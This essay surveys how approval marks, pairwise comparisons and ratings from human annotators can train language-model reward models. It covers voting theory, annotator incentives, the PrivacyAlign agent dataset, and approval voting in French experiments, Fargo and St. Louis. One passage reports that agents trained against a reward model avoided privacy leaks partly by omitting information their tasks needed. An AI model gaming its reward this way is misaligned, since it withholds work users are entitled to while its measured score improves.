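Rankings help when all the points lie on a line. In that case, combining them with relative approvals achieves a distortion of about 1.83 without known distances, while approvals with known distances achieve a worse 2. The rule that achieves 1.83 narrows the list to two responses and then takes a weighted majority vote. Votes from annotators who approve both responses have a weight of 1, and all other votes have a weight of about 2.41. An annotator who approves only one of the two probably has a stronger preference than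 one who approves both, and neither a ranking nor a plain approval count weights votes to reflect this.

Applying these results to language models would require a distance between texts that matches how differently annotators value them. Distances between embeddings, the numerical representations that models compute from text, may not match those differences. The relative threshold also loses one advantage of combined ballots, because every annotator has to approve at least a favorite.

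### Annotation that already records both

Some annotation projects collect judgments of quality and comparisons together, though they don't always keep both. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes annotators separately rating two completions of the same prompt. If the higher-rated completion fell short of the top rating, the annotator rewrote it. Cohere then turned each pair with unequal ratings into a comparison, left out ties, and used the comparisons to train both the language model and its reward model.

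Cohere could thus tell from the ratings whether the better completion needed more work. A comparison alone loses that information because it treats a pair rated 5 and 4 the same as a pair rated 2 and 1. Recording the strength of the preference would not distinguish these pairs either, since both gaps are one point. A pair of equally excellent completions and a pair of equally useless ones are both discarded as ties.

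A "both bad" button beside a comparison recovers some of the missing approval information. Pressing it in effect submits an empty approval ballot for the pair. But picking a winner still doesn't show whether the annotator approves of both responses, only the winner, or neither. And if the button replaces the comparison, the annotator can't indicate which of two bad responses is worse. Asking for a preference and a separate approval mark on each response avoids both problems.

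In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments in nearly this form about AI agents that write messages or take other actions using a person's emails, calendar and documents. For each scenario, annotators saw two possible actions. They marked whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed, and said which action they preferred overall. The dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. An action with neither fault is close to an approved response, although an annotator could still dislike it for another reason.

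Pairs of annotators agreed on the preference 78.1% of the time, on leaks 78.4% and on omissions 75.8%. However, annotators marked omissions on only 16.5% of responses, so they would often agree about omissions by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.61 for preferences and 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Tamber and colleagues explain that annotators did not see all the material available to the agent, and often noticed that one response left something out only because the other included it.

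### One loss for comparisons and marks

A developer can train one reward on both kinds of judgment by adding two losses:

$$\mathcal L(r)=-\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)-\lambda\sum_{(x,y,a)}\Big[a\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)+(1-a)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)\Big].$$

The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons. The second runs over individual marks, with $a=1$ for an approval and $a=0$ for a rejection, and $\lambda$ sets how much the marks count. A score of zero now means that the model predicts half the annotators would approve the response.

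Comparisons alone cannot determine this zero point. Suppose two prompts each have two responses, and on both prompts 73% of annotators prefer the first response. On one prompt, 88% approve the first response and 73% the second. On the other, 27% approve the first and 12% the second. The comparison loss only requires a gap of one point between the scores on each prompt, so it can't distinguish the two prompts. The joint loss gives scores of 2 and 1 on the first prompt and −1 and −2 on the second.

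When annotators disagree, the joint loss is also a voting rule. Suppose $n$ annotators compare and mark every response to one prompt, and each response has its own score. If $b(y)$ is the number of Borda points for $y$ and $s(y)$ its approval score, setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$n\sum_{z\ne y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\lambda n\,\sigma\big(r(y)\big)=b(y)+\lambda\,s(y).$$

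The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the fitted reward ranks responses by $b(y)+\lambda s(y)$, their Borda points plus $\lambda$ times their approvals.

For the eleven annotators, the Borda points are 10 for A, 10 for B and 13 for C. If they approve only their favorites, the totals are $10+5\lambda$, $10+4\lambda$ and $13+2\lambda$, so C wins when $\lambda$ is below 1 and A wins when it is above 1. If the two who rank C first also approve B, then B overtakes C at $\lambda=0.75$. If everyone also approves their second choice, C wins for any $\lambda$. Therefore, $\lambda$ controls how much the annotators' approval thresholds can affect the result.

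Because these totals add up over annotators, the joint loss is consistent, unlike preference approval voting. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets more Borda points and at least as many approvals, so the two cannot tie. The tradeoff is that a majority's first choice can lose. Near-copies remain a problem because they change the Borda points.

The weighted vote on a line suggests setting $\lambda=\sqrt2$. With only two responses, an annotator who approves just one of them counts $1+\lambda$ times as much under the joint loss as one who approves both. This value of $\lambda$ therefore matches the vote's weight of 2.41, provided annotators use the relative threshold the theorem assumes.

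Fixing the zero point does not by itself make the policy avoid unacceptable responses. Under the standard training objective, only the gaps between scores on the same prompt matter, so scores of 2 and 1 have the same effect as scores of −1 and −2. A developer can use the zero point outside training, for instance to withhold any response that scores below it, or can train on $\log\sigma(r)$ instead of $r$. Training on $\log\sigma(r)$ shrinks the gap between the two acceptable responses from 1 to 0.19, but the gap between the two unacceptable ones only to 0.81, so training concentrates on prompts where the model still does badly.

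### Training on preferences and leak labels

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on preferences and leak labels together, though not with this loss. Each reward model was a small language model that read a scenario and two responses, stated whether each response leaked, and gave a preference score from −2 to 2. They used reinforcement learning to reward each model for matching the average preference and the share of annotators who had marked a leak. On 200 held-out pairs, training raised accuracy at predicting the preferred response or a tie from 43–52% to 77–83%, and accuracy on leaks from 44–49% to 77–82%.

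The researchers then used these reward models to train three small agents. They compared the results with a second reward, which came from an untrained language model given the human annotations for the same scenario, including the omission labels and written explanations. Two larger AI models, also given human annotations, evaluated the agents' responses.

| Agent | Measure | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge that reads annotations |
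|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Leaks | 63.0% | 35.1% | 40.8% |
| | Omissions | 49.4% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| | Neither fault | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Leaks | 74.6% | 46.8% | 41.2% |
| | Omissions | 41.2% | 59.3% | 48.8% |
| | Neither fault | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Leaks | 56.1% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| | Omissions | 53.4% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| | Neither fault | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

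The trained reward models made all three agents leak much less, and the share of responses with neither fault rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. This comparison doesn't isolate what the leak labels added to the preferences, because both rewards used both kinds of judgment. The policy training also didn't use a zero point. Each response's reward was its average margin over three other responses to the same scenario, so if all four leaked, the agent still learned to favor the least bad one.

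Omissions became more common in all three agents trained with the reward models. Tamber and colleagues had left the omission labels out of the reward models' training because annotators used them too rarely to give a reliable signal, so the agents could avoid leaks by withholding information the task needed. With the judge that read all the annotations, omissions rose much less in two agents and fell slightly in the third.

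## Approvals as evidence from fallible annotators

For the prompt about a chemical reaction, disagreement means that somebody is wrong. Suppose exactly one explanation on the list is correct. An approval then means that the annotator thinks the explanation may be correct, rather than that they like it, and the developer has to infer from the ballots which one is correct.

*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) illustrates what approvals can add with an example of two people labeling a photograph of a big cat. One is sure that it shows a cheetah or a leopard, and the other that it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each can pick only one label, they may pick "leopard" and "jaguar", which leaves a tie. If each marks every label that could be right, "cheetah" gets two marks, while "leopard" and "jaguar" get one each.

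Most of the evidence on this use of approvals comes from experiments in which people were paid to label images and text. None of these experiments trained a language model.

### When a plain count is the best guess

A noise model gives the probability of each possible ballot if a particular response is correct. For each response, the developer calculates how probable the actual ballots would be if that response were correct, then picks the response that makes them most probable, which is called the maximum likelihood estimate.

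One simple noise model goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on majority decisions. In a version for approval ballots, each annotator marks the correct response with probability $p$ and each wrong response with probability $1-p$, independently. To compare responses $a$ and $b$, we can ignore annotators who marked both or neither, because their ballots are equally probable whichever of the two is correct. A ballot with $a$ but not $b$ has a probability proportional to $p^2$ if $a$ is correct and to $(1-p)^2$ if $b$ is. Multiplying over all annotators gives

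$$\frac{\Pr(\text{ballots}\mid a\text{ correct})}{\Pr(\text{ballots}\mid b\text{ correct})}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{2\,(s(a)-s(b))},$$

where $s$ is the approval score. If $p=0.8$, a lead of one mark makes the ballots 16 times as probable under $a$ as under $b$. So when all annotators are equally reliable and $p$ is above one half, the most approved response is the best guess.

Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015), ask how far this result depends on the noise model. They assume the responses have a true ranking from best to worst. Each annotator perceives a distorted copy of it and approves the top $k$ responses, where the developer chooses $k$. The probability of a distorted ranking shrinks by a constant factor with each unit of distance from the true one. If distance is the number of pairs of responses that the two rankings order differently,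 the most approved responses are exactly the ones most likely to be best.

Under four other measures of distance, counting marks can select a response that isn't the most likely to be the best. Suppose five annotators mark two responses each: two mark {Q, R}, and the others mark {P, S}, {P, Q} and {P, R}. P, Q and R tie with three marks each, but under three of those measures Q and R are each more likely than P to be the best. The tie arises because counting ignores which responses people marked together. That information doesn't exist when everyone marks exactly one response, or all but one, and Procaccia and Shah prove that counting is optimal in those cases under mild conditions.

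Procaccia and Shah also measured how much accuracy plain counting loses on real judgments. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had ranked four images by the number of dots in them, or four states of a sliding puzzle by their distance from the solution. Procaccia and Shah kept only each worker's top two choices. They then compared a plain count with a maximum likelihood rule that used 90% of the data to learn how often people choose each pair. The learned rule found the best option more often, but by at most 4.5%. It also needs much more data as lists grow, since there are six ways to mark two options out of four but 126 ways to mark four out of nine. A developer who fixes the number of marks therefore loses little accuracy by counting them.

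### Why a short ballot might count for more

Requiring a fixed number of marks hides how sure each annotator is. Given the choice, someone who knows the answer will mark one response, and someone with no idea may mark nearly all of them. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) lets annotators mark as many options as they like and gives more weight to ballots with fewer marks. If people are trying to identify a spoken language, a listener who marks only Arabic and Hebrew probably recognized more of what they heard than a listener who also marks Persian and Turkish.

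Their first noise model uses the Jaccard distance between the correct response $a$ and the ballot $A$. This is 1 minus the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. If the ballot contains $a$, the overlap is 1 and the union is the ballot itself, so the distance is $1-1/|A|$. If it doesn't contain $a$, the distance is 1. The probability of a ballot is proportional to $\phi^{\,\text{distance}}$, for some $\phi$ between 0 and 1 that all $n$ annotators share. The probability of all the ballots together is then proportional to

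$$\phi^{\,n-\sum_{i:\,a\in A_i}1/|A_i|}.$$

Because $\phi$ is less than 1, the best guess under this model is the response with the largest sum of $1/|A_i|$ over the annotators who marked it. This supports the split vote considered earlier, in which each annotator divides one vote equally among the responses they mark.

The second model is Condorcet's, except that each annotator $i$ has their own reliability $p_i$. Each mark then carries a weight of $\log\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$. The developer doesn't know $p_i$, but the length of the ballot gives a clue. With $m$ responses, an annotator marks the correct one with probability $p$ and each of the $m-1$ wrong ones with probability $1-p$, so the expected length is

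$$p+(m-1)(1-p)=(m-1)-(m-2)\,p.$$

Setting this equal to the actual length $|A|$ gives the estimate $\hat p=(m-1-|A|)/(m-2)$. If an annotator approves only one response, the estimate is 1 and the weight is infinite, so Allouche and colleagues cap it. The table shows the weights for six responses, with $\hat p$ kept between 0.01 and 0.99.

| Responses marked | Plain count | Jaccard weight | Estimated reliability | Condorcet weight |
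|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −4.60 |

The Condorcet weights are extreme for estimates based on one ballot each. A single-mark ballot outweighs four ballots with two marks each. A ballot that marks half the list has no effect, and a longer one counts against every response it marks, because an annotator with $p$ below one half is less likely to mark the correct response than any given wrong one. Accuracy got worse, perverse as the negative weights seem, when Allouche and colleagues removed them by restricting the estimates to values above one half.

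### Animals, textures and languages

Allouche and colleagues tested the rules on data that Shah's team had collected on Mechanical Turk. Workers identified the animal in each of 16 images and the texture in another 16, with six options per image, and the language of 25 pieces of text, with eight options per piece. Allouche's team drew worker groups of different sizes and checked how often each rule found the right answer.

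They first checked that short ballots were more reliable. For each ballot length $k$, they divided the share of ballots containing the right answer by $k$, which gives the chance that a randomly picked marked option is right. This chance fell for longer ballots in all three tasks, but some of the fall is unavoidable because the measure cannot exceed $1/k$. If single-mark ballots are right 60% of the time, two-mark ballots must score lower, since they would reach only 50% even if every one contained the answer.

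The accuracy of the rules is better evidence. Splitting each vote by ballot length, as in the Jaccard model, did slightly better than a plain count in all three tasks, mainly when there were few workers. The Condorcet rule did significantly better than a plain count on animals and languages, especially with larger groups. On textures it gave no gain, and only matched the plain count as the number of workers grew. Allouche and colleagues suggest that one ballot may not be enough to estimate a person's reliability. A developer with many ballots from the same annotator could estimate reliability from all of them, or from questions with known answers.

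Weighting by length can also fail when mistaken annotators are confident. Suppose two novices share a misconception about the reaction and mark only the wrong explanation, W. Three chemists are less sure, so two of them mark the correct explanation, R, along with S, and the third marks R and T. R wins a plain count by three marks to two, but if each person's vote is split equally among the explanations they mark, W wins by 2 to 1.5. Allouche and colleagues name two ways their method can fail, this one and people not marking honestly.

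Near-copies are a problem here too, because they share a split vote. The effect is worse under the Condorcet rule. If four of six responses give the same correct explanation in different words, and a chemist approves all four, the chemist's marks count against them. To avoid this, the developer would first have to group responses that give the same answer and then count marks by group.

On a question of value, a long ballot may reflect tolerance rather than ignorance. On the prompt about closing a city center to cars, C won the plain count with seven marks. The five annotators who prefer A also mark C, the two who prefer C also mark B, and the four who prefer B mark nothing else. If each annotator splits one vote equally among the options they mark, B wins with 5, against 3.5 for C and 2.5 for A, although seven of the eleven prefer C to B. Splitting votes shifts influence from annotators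 willing to compromise to the four who would accept only their favorite, and anyone who knew the rule could gain influence by marking fewer options. A developer should therefore weight ballots by length only on prompts where the length shows how much the annotator knows.

### Paying for honest marks

Paid workers have a simpler reason to mark dishonestly, which is to save effort. If the pay is fixed, marking every option is the quickest way to collect it. Shah and colleagues therefore designed a bonus that depends on a few check questions, to which the developer already knows the answers. The developer mixes them in at random, so workers can't tell which questions count. If a worker marks $k_j$ options on check question $j$, the bonus is

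$$b\,(1-\rho)^{\sum_j (k_j-1)}$$

provided that the worker marked the right answer to every check question. Otherwise it is zero. Here $b$ is the full bonus and $\rho$ is the penalty for each extra option. With $\rho=0.1$ and three check questions, a worker who marks one, two and three options and never misses the right answer gets 73% of the bonus. Someone who marks all six options every time still gets 21%.

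The aim is for workers to mark every option they think has any chance of being right, and no others. Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can achieve this for all possible beliefs. With one question and two options, a worker who is certain of the first option must earn more by marking it alone than by marking both. Suppose the bonus is $1 for marking only the right option and 90 cents for marking both. A worker who gives the second option a 5% chance should mark both, but marking only the first pays 95 cents on average. If the gap between the two bonuses is smaller, the same problem arises for workers who give the second option a smaller chance.

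They get around this by assuming that beliefs are coarse, so that a worker gives each option either no chance or a chance greater than $\rho$. They defend the assumption with psychological research suggesting that people can distinguish only about seven levels of most quantities. Under this assumption, the bonus rewards honest marking, and it pays a worker who marks everything less than any other rule that rewards honest marking would.

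The rule still has a predictable effect when beliefs are finer than this. A worker who wants the highest expected pay marks options in order of probability, as long as each new one makes up more than a share $\rho$ of the total probability marked, including its own. Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and a worker gives four options chances of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%. The second option makes up a third of the total for the first two, so the worker marks it. The third makes up only about 7% of the total for the first three, so the worker stops. In effect, the penalty sets the same approval threshold for everyone who responds to the incentive in this way, which written instructions can't guarantee.

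Shah and colleagues also describe a rule with a more direct threshold. It adds one unit of pay if the worker marks the right answer and deducts $\sigma$ for each option marked. Marking an option with probability $q$ of being right changes expected pay by $q-\sigma$, so the worker gains by marking it exactly when $q$ is above $\sigma$. A developer could set $\sigma = 0.2$ to ask for every explanation that an annotator considers at least 20% likely to be correct. The proof covers questions with three or more options and thresholds below one half.

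The researchers tried the first rule in three Mechanical Turk experiments, on languages, animals and textures, with over 200 workers in each. They randomly assigned workers to four conditions: two allowed only one answer per question, and two allowed several, with either a fixed bonus or the new one. More than 40% of responses marked two or three options. In every experiment, the number of options marked and the correctness of the answers, taken together, differed significantly between the two conditions that allowed several answers. This shows that the payment rule changed workers' behavior, but not that it made the combined labels more accurate. Workers' comments on the format and the payment were mostly neutral, with some positive and none negative.

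### When nobody knows the right answer

A bonus of this kind needs check questions with known answers, and most preference judgments have no known answer. If a developer used the majority's opinion as the answer instead, annotators with other views would earn more by predicting the majority than by reporting what they think. The data would then show less disagreement than there is.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a company could monitor preference annotators. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The usual check is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs, but when careful people disagree about a pair, matching the expert is weak evidence that the annotator was paying attention. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, even the best possible test would need 100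 to 500 checked pairs to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who sometimes guesses, and a company that could pay experts to check that many could have them do the annotation instead.

Their alternative is to show the same annotator some pairs twice. The two answers then match with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ allows for honest changes of mind. With $\delta=0.1$, a fully attentive annotator matches 95% of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs 86%. Nobody has to agree with anyone else, which makes the method suitable for questions of value. But the model assumes that careless annotators answer at random, and someone who always picks the longer response would be perfectly consistent. Approval ballots make this easier still, because an annotator can mark every response both times. A developer would have to watch for ballots that never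 vary as well as ballots that don't match.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, keep the known answers but look for pairs on which nearly everyone would agree and which resemble the rest of the task. To find them, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On the most confident tenth, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets.

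They tested such questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, and compared them with a standard attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the check questions right were also more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed one, and the gap was larger with the realistic questions than with the instructions.

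Easy check questions are good at detecting carelessness, but using only easy ones would undermine the payment rule of Shah and colleagues, which works because any question might be a check. Annotators who face a hard question could then guess that it won't affect their pay, so they would have no financial reason to mark a second plausible answer. To reward honest uncertainty about difficult chemistry, a developer would need some difficult questions that experts have already settled.

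The form of the bonus also affects how much a company loses because it can't observe effort directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that this loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks, if pay rises steadily with the rate of matching answers, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ if the company pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. Liu, Cai and colleagues explain that as a pass-fail test becomes more precise, annotators can safely reduce their effort until they only just pass.

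### How fine should a judgment be?

Developers can ask annotators for yes-or-no approvals or for ratings on a finer scale. Two papers from July 2025 seem to disagree about whether the extra detail helps.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older and younger relatives at holiday gatherings. The workers answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers tried to predict the answers of about half the workers from those of some of the others. A simple method averaged the known answers and adjusted the result toward a typical distribution. The other method used a neural network that had learned from other questions how each person's answers related to the group's.

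On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer people to match the simple method. With answers grouped into five levels, it needed 44% fewer, but with two levels it needed about 17 people where the simple method needed 18. One reason is that the network can learn which people score harshly. If a person who usually gives low scores gives a high one, others probably scored the item even higher, and a yes-or-no answer hides most of this information.

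These figures compare two ways of combining the same answers, so they don't show how many yes-or-no answers are worth one rating. The network also needs training data. Using measures closer to reward-model training, Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical project with 10,000 questions would save about 20% in total on a five-point scale. They were also predicting the spread of opinion, which a developer needs for the prompt about cars but not for the one about chemistry. In practice, a developer who combines yes-or-no answers to separate questions gains little from replacing a simple average. A ballot on several responses gives more information than one such answer, because the number of approvals also shows how strict the annotator was.

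In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study comparisons rather than approvals, and argue for recording only which item someone prefers, not how strongly. Suppose six people slightly prefer X and score it 1 point ahead, while two strongly prefer Y and score it 4 points ahead. Adding the points puts Y ahead by 8 to 6, but counting people puts X ahead by 6 to 2. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, counting people recovers the true order more reliably than adding points.

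The proof depends on the assumption that the true gap between two items affects which one a person prefers but, given that preference, not how strong the person says it is. The stated strength is therefore pure noise, and discarding it can only help a method that adds up scores. In a test on film ratings from the MovieLens website, counting how many people preferred each film predicted other users' preferences between two films more accurately than adding rating differences. But the test measured only which film each user preferred, so it favored the method that counts preferences.

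The two results are compatible. Extra detail helps if it is related to what the developer wants to know and the method of combining answers can use it. On factual prompts, a developer can test the first condition before choosing a format by asking annotators to rate their confidence on questions with known answers and checking whether the more confident answers are more often right. If they aren't, the developer loses no usable information by collecting plain approvals instead.

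## How people fill in approval ballots

Where people set their approval thresholds is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from voters, especially in France, where researchers have run mock elections alongside presidential elections since 2002.

### Approval ballots at French polling stations

During the first round of the 2002 election, a team that included Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten set up extra voting booths beside the official ones at six polling stations in two towns. People who had just voted could fill in a second, anonymous ballot that listed the same 16 candidates, putting a cross beside as many names as they liked. In 2007 Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim ran a similar experiment with 12 candidates at six polling stations in three other towns. Neither experiment affected the official result. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*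 (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) describes both.

Almost everyone could use the ballot. Only 10 of the 2,597 participants in 2002 spoiled theirs, and 23 of the 2,836 in 2007. Most people also marked more than one name:

| Candidates approved | 2002 (16 candidates) | 2007 (12 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| One | 11.1% | 26.2% |
| Two | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| Three | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Four or more | 35.3% | 13.5% |
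| Average number | 3.15 | 2.23 |

Baujard and Igersheim attribute the lower average in 2007 partly to the field of candidates. Many voters who approved only one candidate chose Nicolas Sarkozy, the only candidate of the traditional right that year.

The 2007 ballot sheet also asked voters to grade every candidate 0, 1 or 2. Of the 120 people who approved nobody, only 10 left the grades blank too, and many of the others gave a few 1s and no 2s. These voters had opinions about the candidates but weren't enthusiastic enough to approve any of them. The grades may also have reduced the number of approvals, since voters who could record mild support as a 1 had less reason to approve as well. A developer who collects ratings and approvals on the same screen might see the same effect.

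Participation was high for a volunteer study, at 77.6% of the people who voted officially at those stations in 2002 and 61.6% in 2007. But participants differed politically from the other voters. Few supporters of the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen joined the 2002 experiment. In 2007, Sarkozy's voters took part more readily than others, and those of the centrist François Bayrou slightly less. Orsay, a town with many universities and research institutes, supplied 86% of the 2002 participants. Fewer than half of the 2007 participants returned a questionnaire, so the data on what people thought of the ballot are even more selective. Of those who answered, 83.5% found approval voting at least somewhat clear, compared with 89.2% for the grades.

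### Which candidates gain

To estimate how France as a whole would have voted, the researchers had to correct for who took part and for the choice of towns. They used a model in which each candidate $c$ has a "lever" $\lambda_c$, which measures how readily approvals of that candidate turn into official votes. For someone who approves the set $B$, the chance of having voted for $c$ is

$$\Pr(c\mid B)=\frac{\lambda_c}{\sum_{d\in B}\lambda_d}.$$

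In the village of Gy-les-Nonains in 2002, the lever was 1 for the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, and 0.7 for the Socialist Lionel Jospin. A person who approved only those two therefore had an estimated 59% chance of having voted for Chirac. The researchers used the levers to estimate national approval rates from official votes.

| Election | Candidate | Official first-round vote | Estimated approval |
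|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Chirac | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| | Le Pen | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| | Jospin | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| | Bayrou | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| 2007 | Sarkozy | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| | Royal (Socialist) | 25.9% | 41.6% |
| | Bayrou | 18.8% | 42.8% |
| | Le Pen | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| | Voynet (Green) | 1.6% | 16.6% |

Le Pen reached the runoff in 2002 but came only fourth in estimated approvals. Bayrou came third in the 2007 vote but first in estimated approvals, for much the same reason that C can win among the eleven annotators. Nearly half of the participants who approved Sarkozy, and nearly half of those who approved Ségolène Royal, also approved Bayrou, but only about a fifth of either group approved the other's candidate.

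Bayrou's national victory is less certain than the table suggests. In 2007 his lever was only 0.00465, against 1 for Sarkozy. Under the model, only about one in 200 of the people who approved just those two voted for Bayrou, which is hard to believe. Bayrou also led the uncorrected count, with 1,340 approvals to 1,216 for Sarkozy and 1,176 for Royal, but three towns are a weak basis for naming a national winner.

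Later experiments support the broader pattern. In 2012 researchers invited about 5,000 voters in three cities to grade the candidates, and 2,340 took part. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* concludes that the official two-round system favors "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while grading favors those with support across much of the electorate. *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election* reports that voters approved candidates across political camps, including across the divide between traditional and populist parties, more than the official results suggest.

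### Approval is often stricter than acceptance

Voters in 2007 graded and approved the same candidates on one sheet, so their ballots show roughly where they set their thresholds for approval. Baujard and Igersheim expected voters to give 2 to candidates they preferred, 1 to those they found acceptable, and 0 to those they rejected or felt indifferent about. Most voters kept their approvals for candidates they liked. They gave the middle grade without an approval 5,231 times and with one 2,095 times, so they approved a candidate with that grade only 29% of the time.

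A developer may want annotators to mark every *acceptable* response, but some people may treat the mark as praise and give it only to their favorites. The totals would then count favorites instead of acceptable responses.

Approvals and grades rarely contradicted each other outright. Based on the published percentages, about 3% of approvals went to candidates whom the same voter graded 0 or left ungraded. Roughly 15% of top grades went to candidates whom the voter did not approve.

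The threshold also seems to have varied from candidate to candidate. Of the voters who gave Sarkozy a 1, about 39% also approved him, and the figures for Royal and Bayrou were almost the same. For the Communist candidate, Marie-George Buffet, the figure was only 16%. Perhaps voters approved more readily when a candidate had a chance of winning, even in an experiment with no consequences. Or perhaps a 1 for a leading candidate typically reflected an opinion closer to a 2. Three grades are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the first would violate the assumption that each person applies one threshold to every candidate.

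An unmarked name is ambiguous as well. Many voters in 2007 gave no grade to Gérard Schivardi, a little-known candidate. Baujard and Igersheim had considered a scale of −1, 0 and 1, but a blank would naturally count as 0, so a candidate nobody knew could beat one whom voters had graded −1. Similarly, an annotator filling in an approval ballot may leave a response unmarked after rejecting it or without reading it. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by requiring an explicit yes or no for each response.

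The labels on the scale matter too. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found with the 2012 data that people do not treat different scales as equivalent. Negative grades have a symbolic force that affects some candidates more than others. Annotators may therefore respond differently to "reject" than to "do not approve", even if a developer codes both as zero.

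### Ballots that count: Fargo and St. Louis

Two American cities have used approval voting in binding elections, where voters have a reason to think about who might win. Fargo, North Dakota, used it in 2020, 2022 and 2024. St. Louis, Missouri, uses it in city primaries, where the two candidates with the most approvals advance to the general election.

In the St. Louis mayoral primary of March 2025, 67.2% of voters approved only one of the four candidates and 26.1% approved two, according to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), an analysis of the individual ballots. About 91% of the ballots with only one approval went to Cara Spencer or Tishaura Jones, the two who advanced. Supporters of the trailing candidates more often approved more than one candidate. Of those who approved Michael Butler, who came third, 84% also approved somebody else, and 61% approved Spencer. This could happen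 if voters whose favorite had little chance also approved a likely winner. But the ballots don't show who anyone's favorite was, so some of Butler's supporters may have liked Spencer more.

When two thirds of voters approve only one option, counting approvals is much like asking people to pick a favorite. Annotators appear to approve options more freely, since both the Malaysian participants who judged model responses and the Mechanical Turk workers often marked more than one. A voter who also approves a rival may help defeat their favorite, but most annotators lose nothing by approving a second response.

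Voters seem to find approval voting manageable. In testimony to the North Dakota legislature, Oxendahl (2025) quoted a June 2020 poll in which 71% of Fargo voters called it easy and 62% said they liked it. The figures come from the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly passed a ban on approval voting in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 it passed *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which prohibits both approval voting and ranked-choice voting, and a new governor signed it. Fargo returned to conventional ballots in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, Ben Koppelman, complained that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle", as MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) reports. Critics of the Borda count make much the same objection. Supporters answer that the system Fargo used before approval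 voting let candidates win with very little support, since two city commissioners won their seats in 2016 with 15% and 16% of the vote.

St. Louis has kept approval voting. Missouri voters approved a constitutional ban on ranked-choice and approval voting in November 2024, but the ban exempts nonpartisan city elections already using such systems, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 7, Require Citizenship to Vote and Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting Amendment*. The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106* (2026), which took effect in March, describes the top-two system as the one in use for regular city elections and submits to voters a proposal to extend it to special elections for aldermen.

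### Controlled comparisons of ballot formats

Real elections provide little evidence about whether another ballot format would work better, because everyone in a city gets the same one. The participatory budgeting experiments provide better evidence because they tested several formats on the same choice. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal found that the format affected both the outcome and how long people took.

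When projects were funded in order of support until the money ran out, the winning set depended heavily on which kind of ballot people had filled in. It is therefore risky to choose a ballot format for convenience and assume the results will stay the same.

But neither this study nor the desert-island experiment tests approval ballots against pairwise comparisons of long texts. A person can understand the description of a new playground in seconds, but an annotator judging an answer about a chemical reaction may have to check several steps of reasoning, which could take far longer than filling in any ballot.

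### Do marks change when the list changes?

Approval voting resists near-copies only if voters mark the other options the same way when an option is added. The election data give a rough idea of how marks vary with the number of options. The figures for races not yet described come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022), *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024) and *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025).

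| Election | Named candidates | Ballots | Marks per ballot | Share of list marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 33,667 | 1.2 | 41% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.4 | 35% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 15,090 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Fargo commission (two seats), 2024 | 7 | 14,781 | 2.2 | 32% |
| French experiment, 2007 | 12 | 2,813 | 2.23 | 19% |
| French experiment, 2002 | 16 | 2,587 | 3.15 | 20% |

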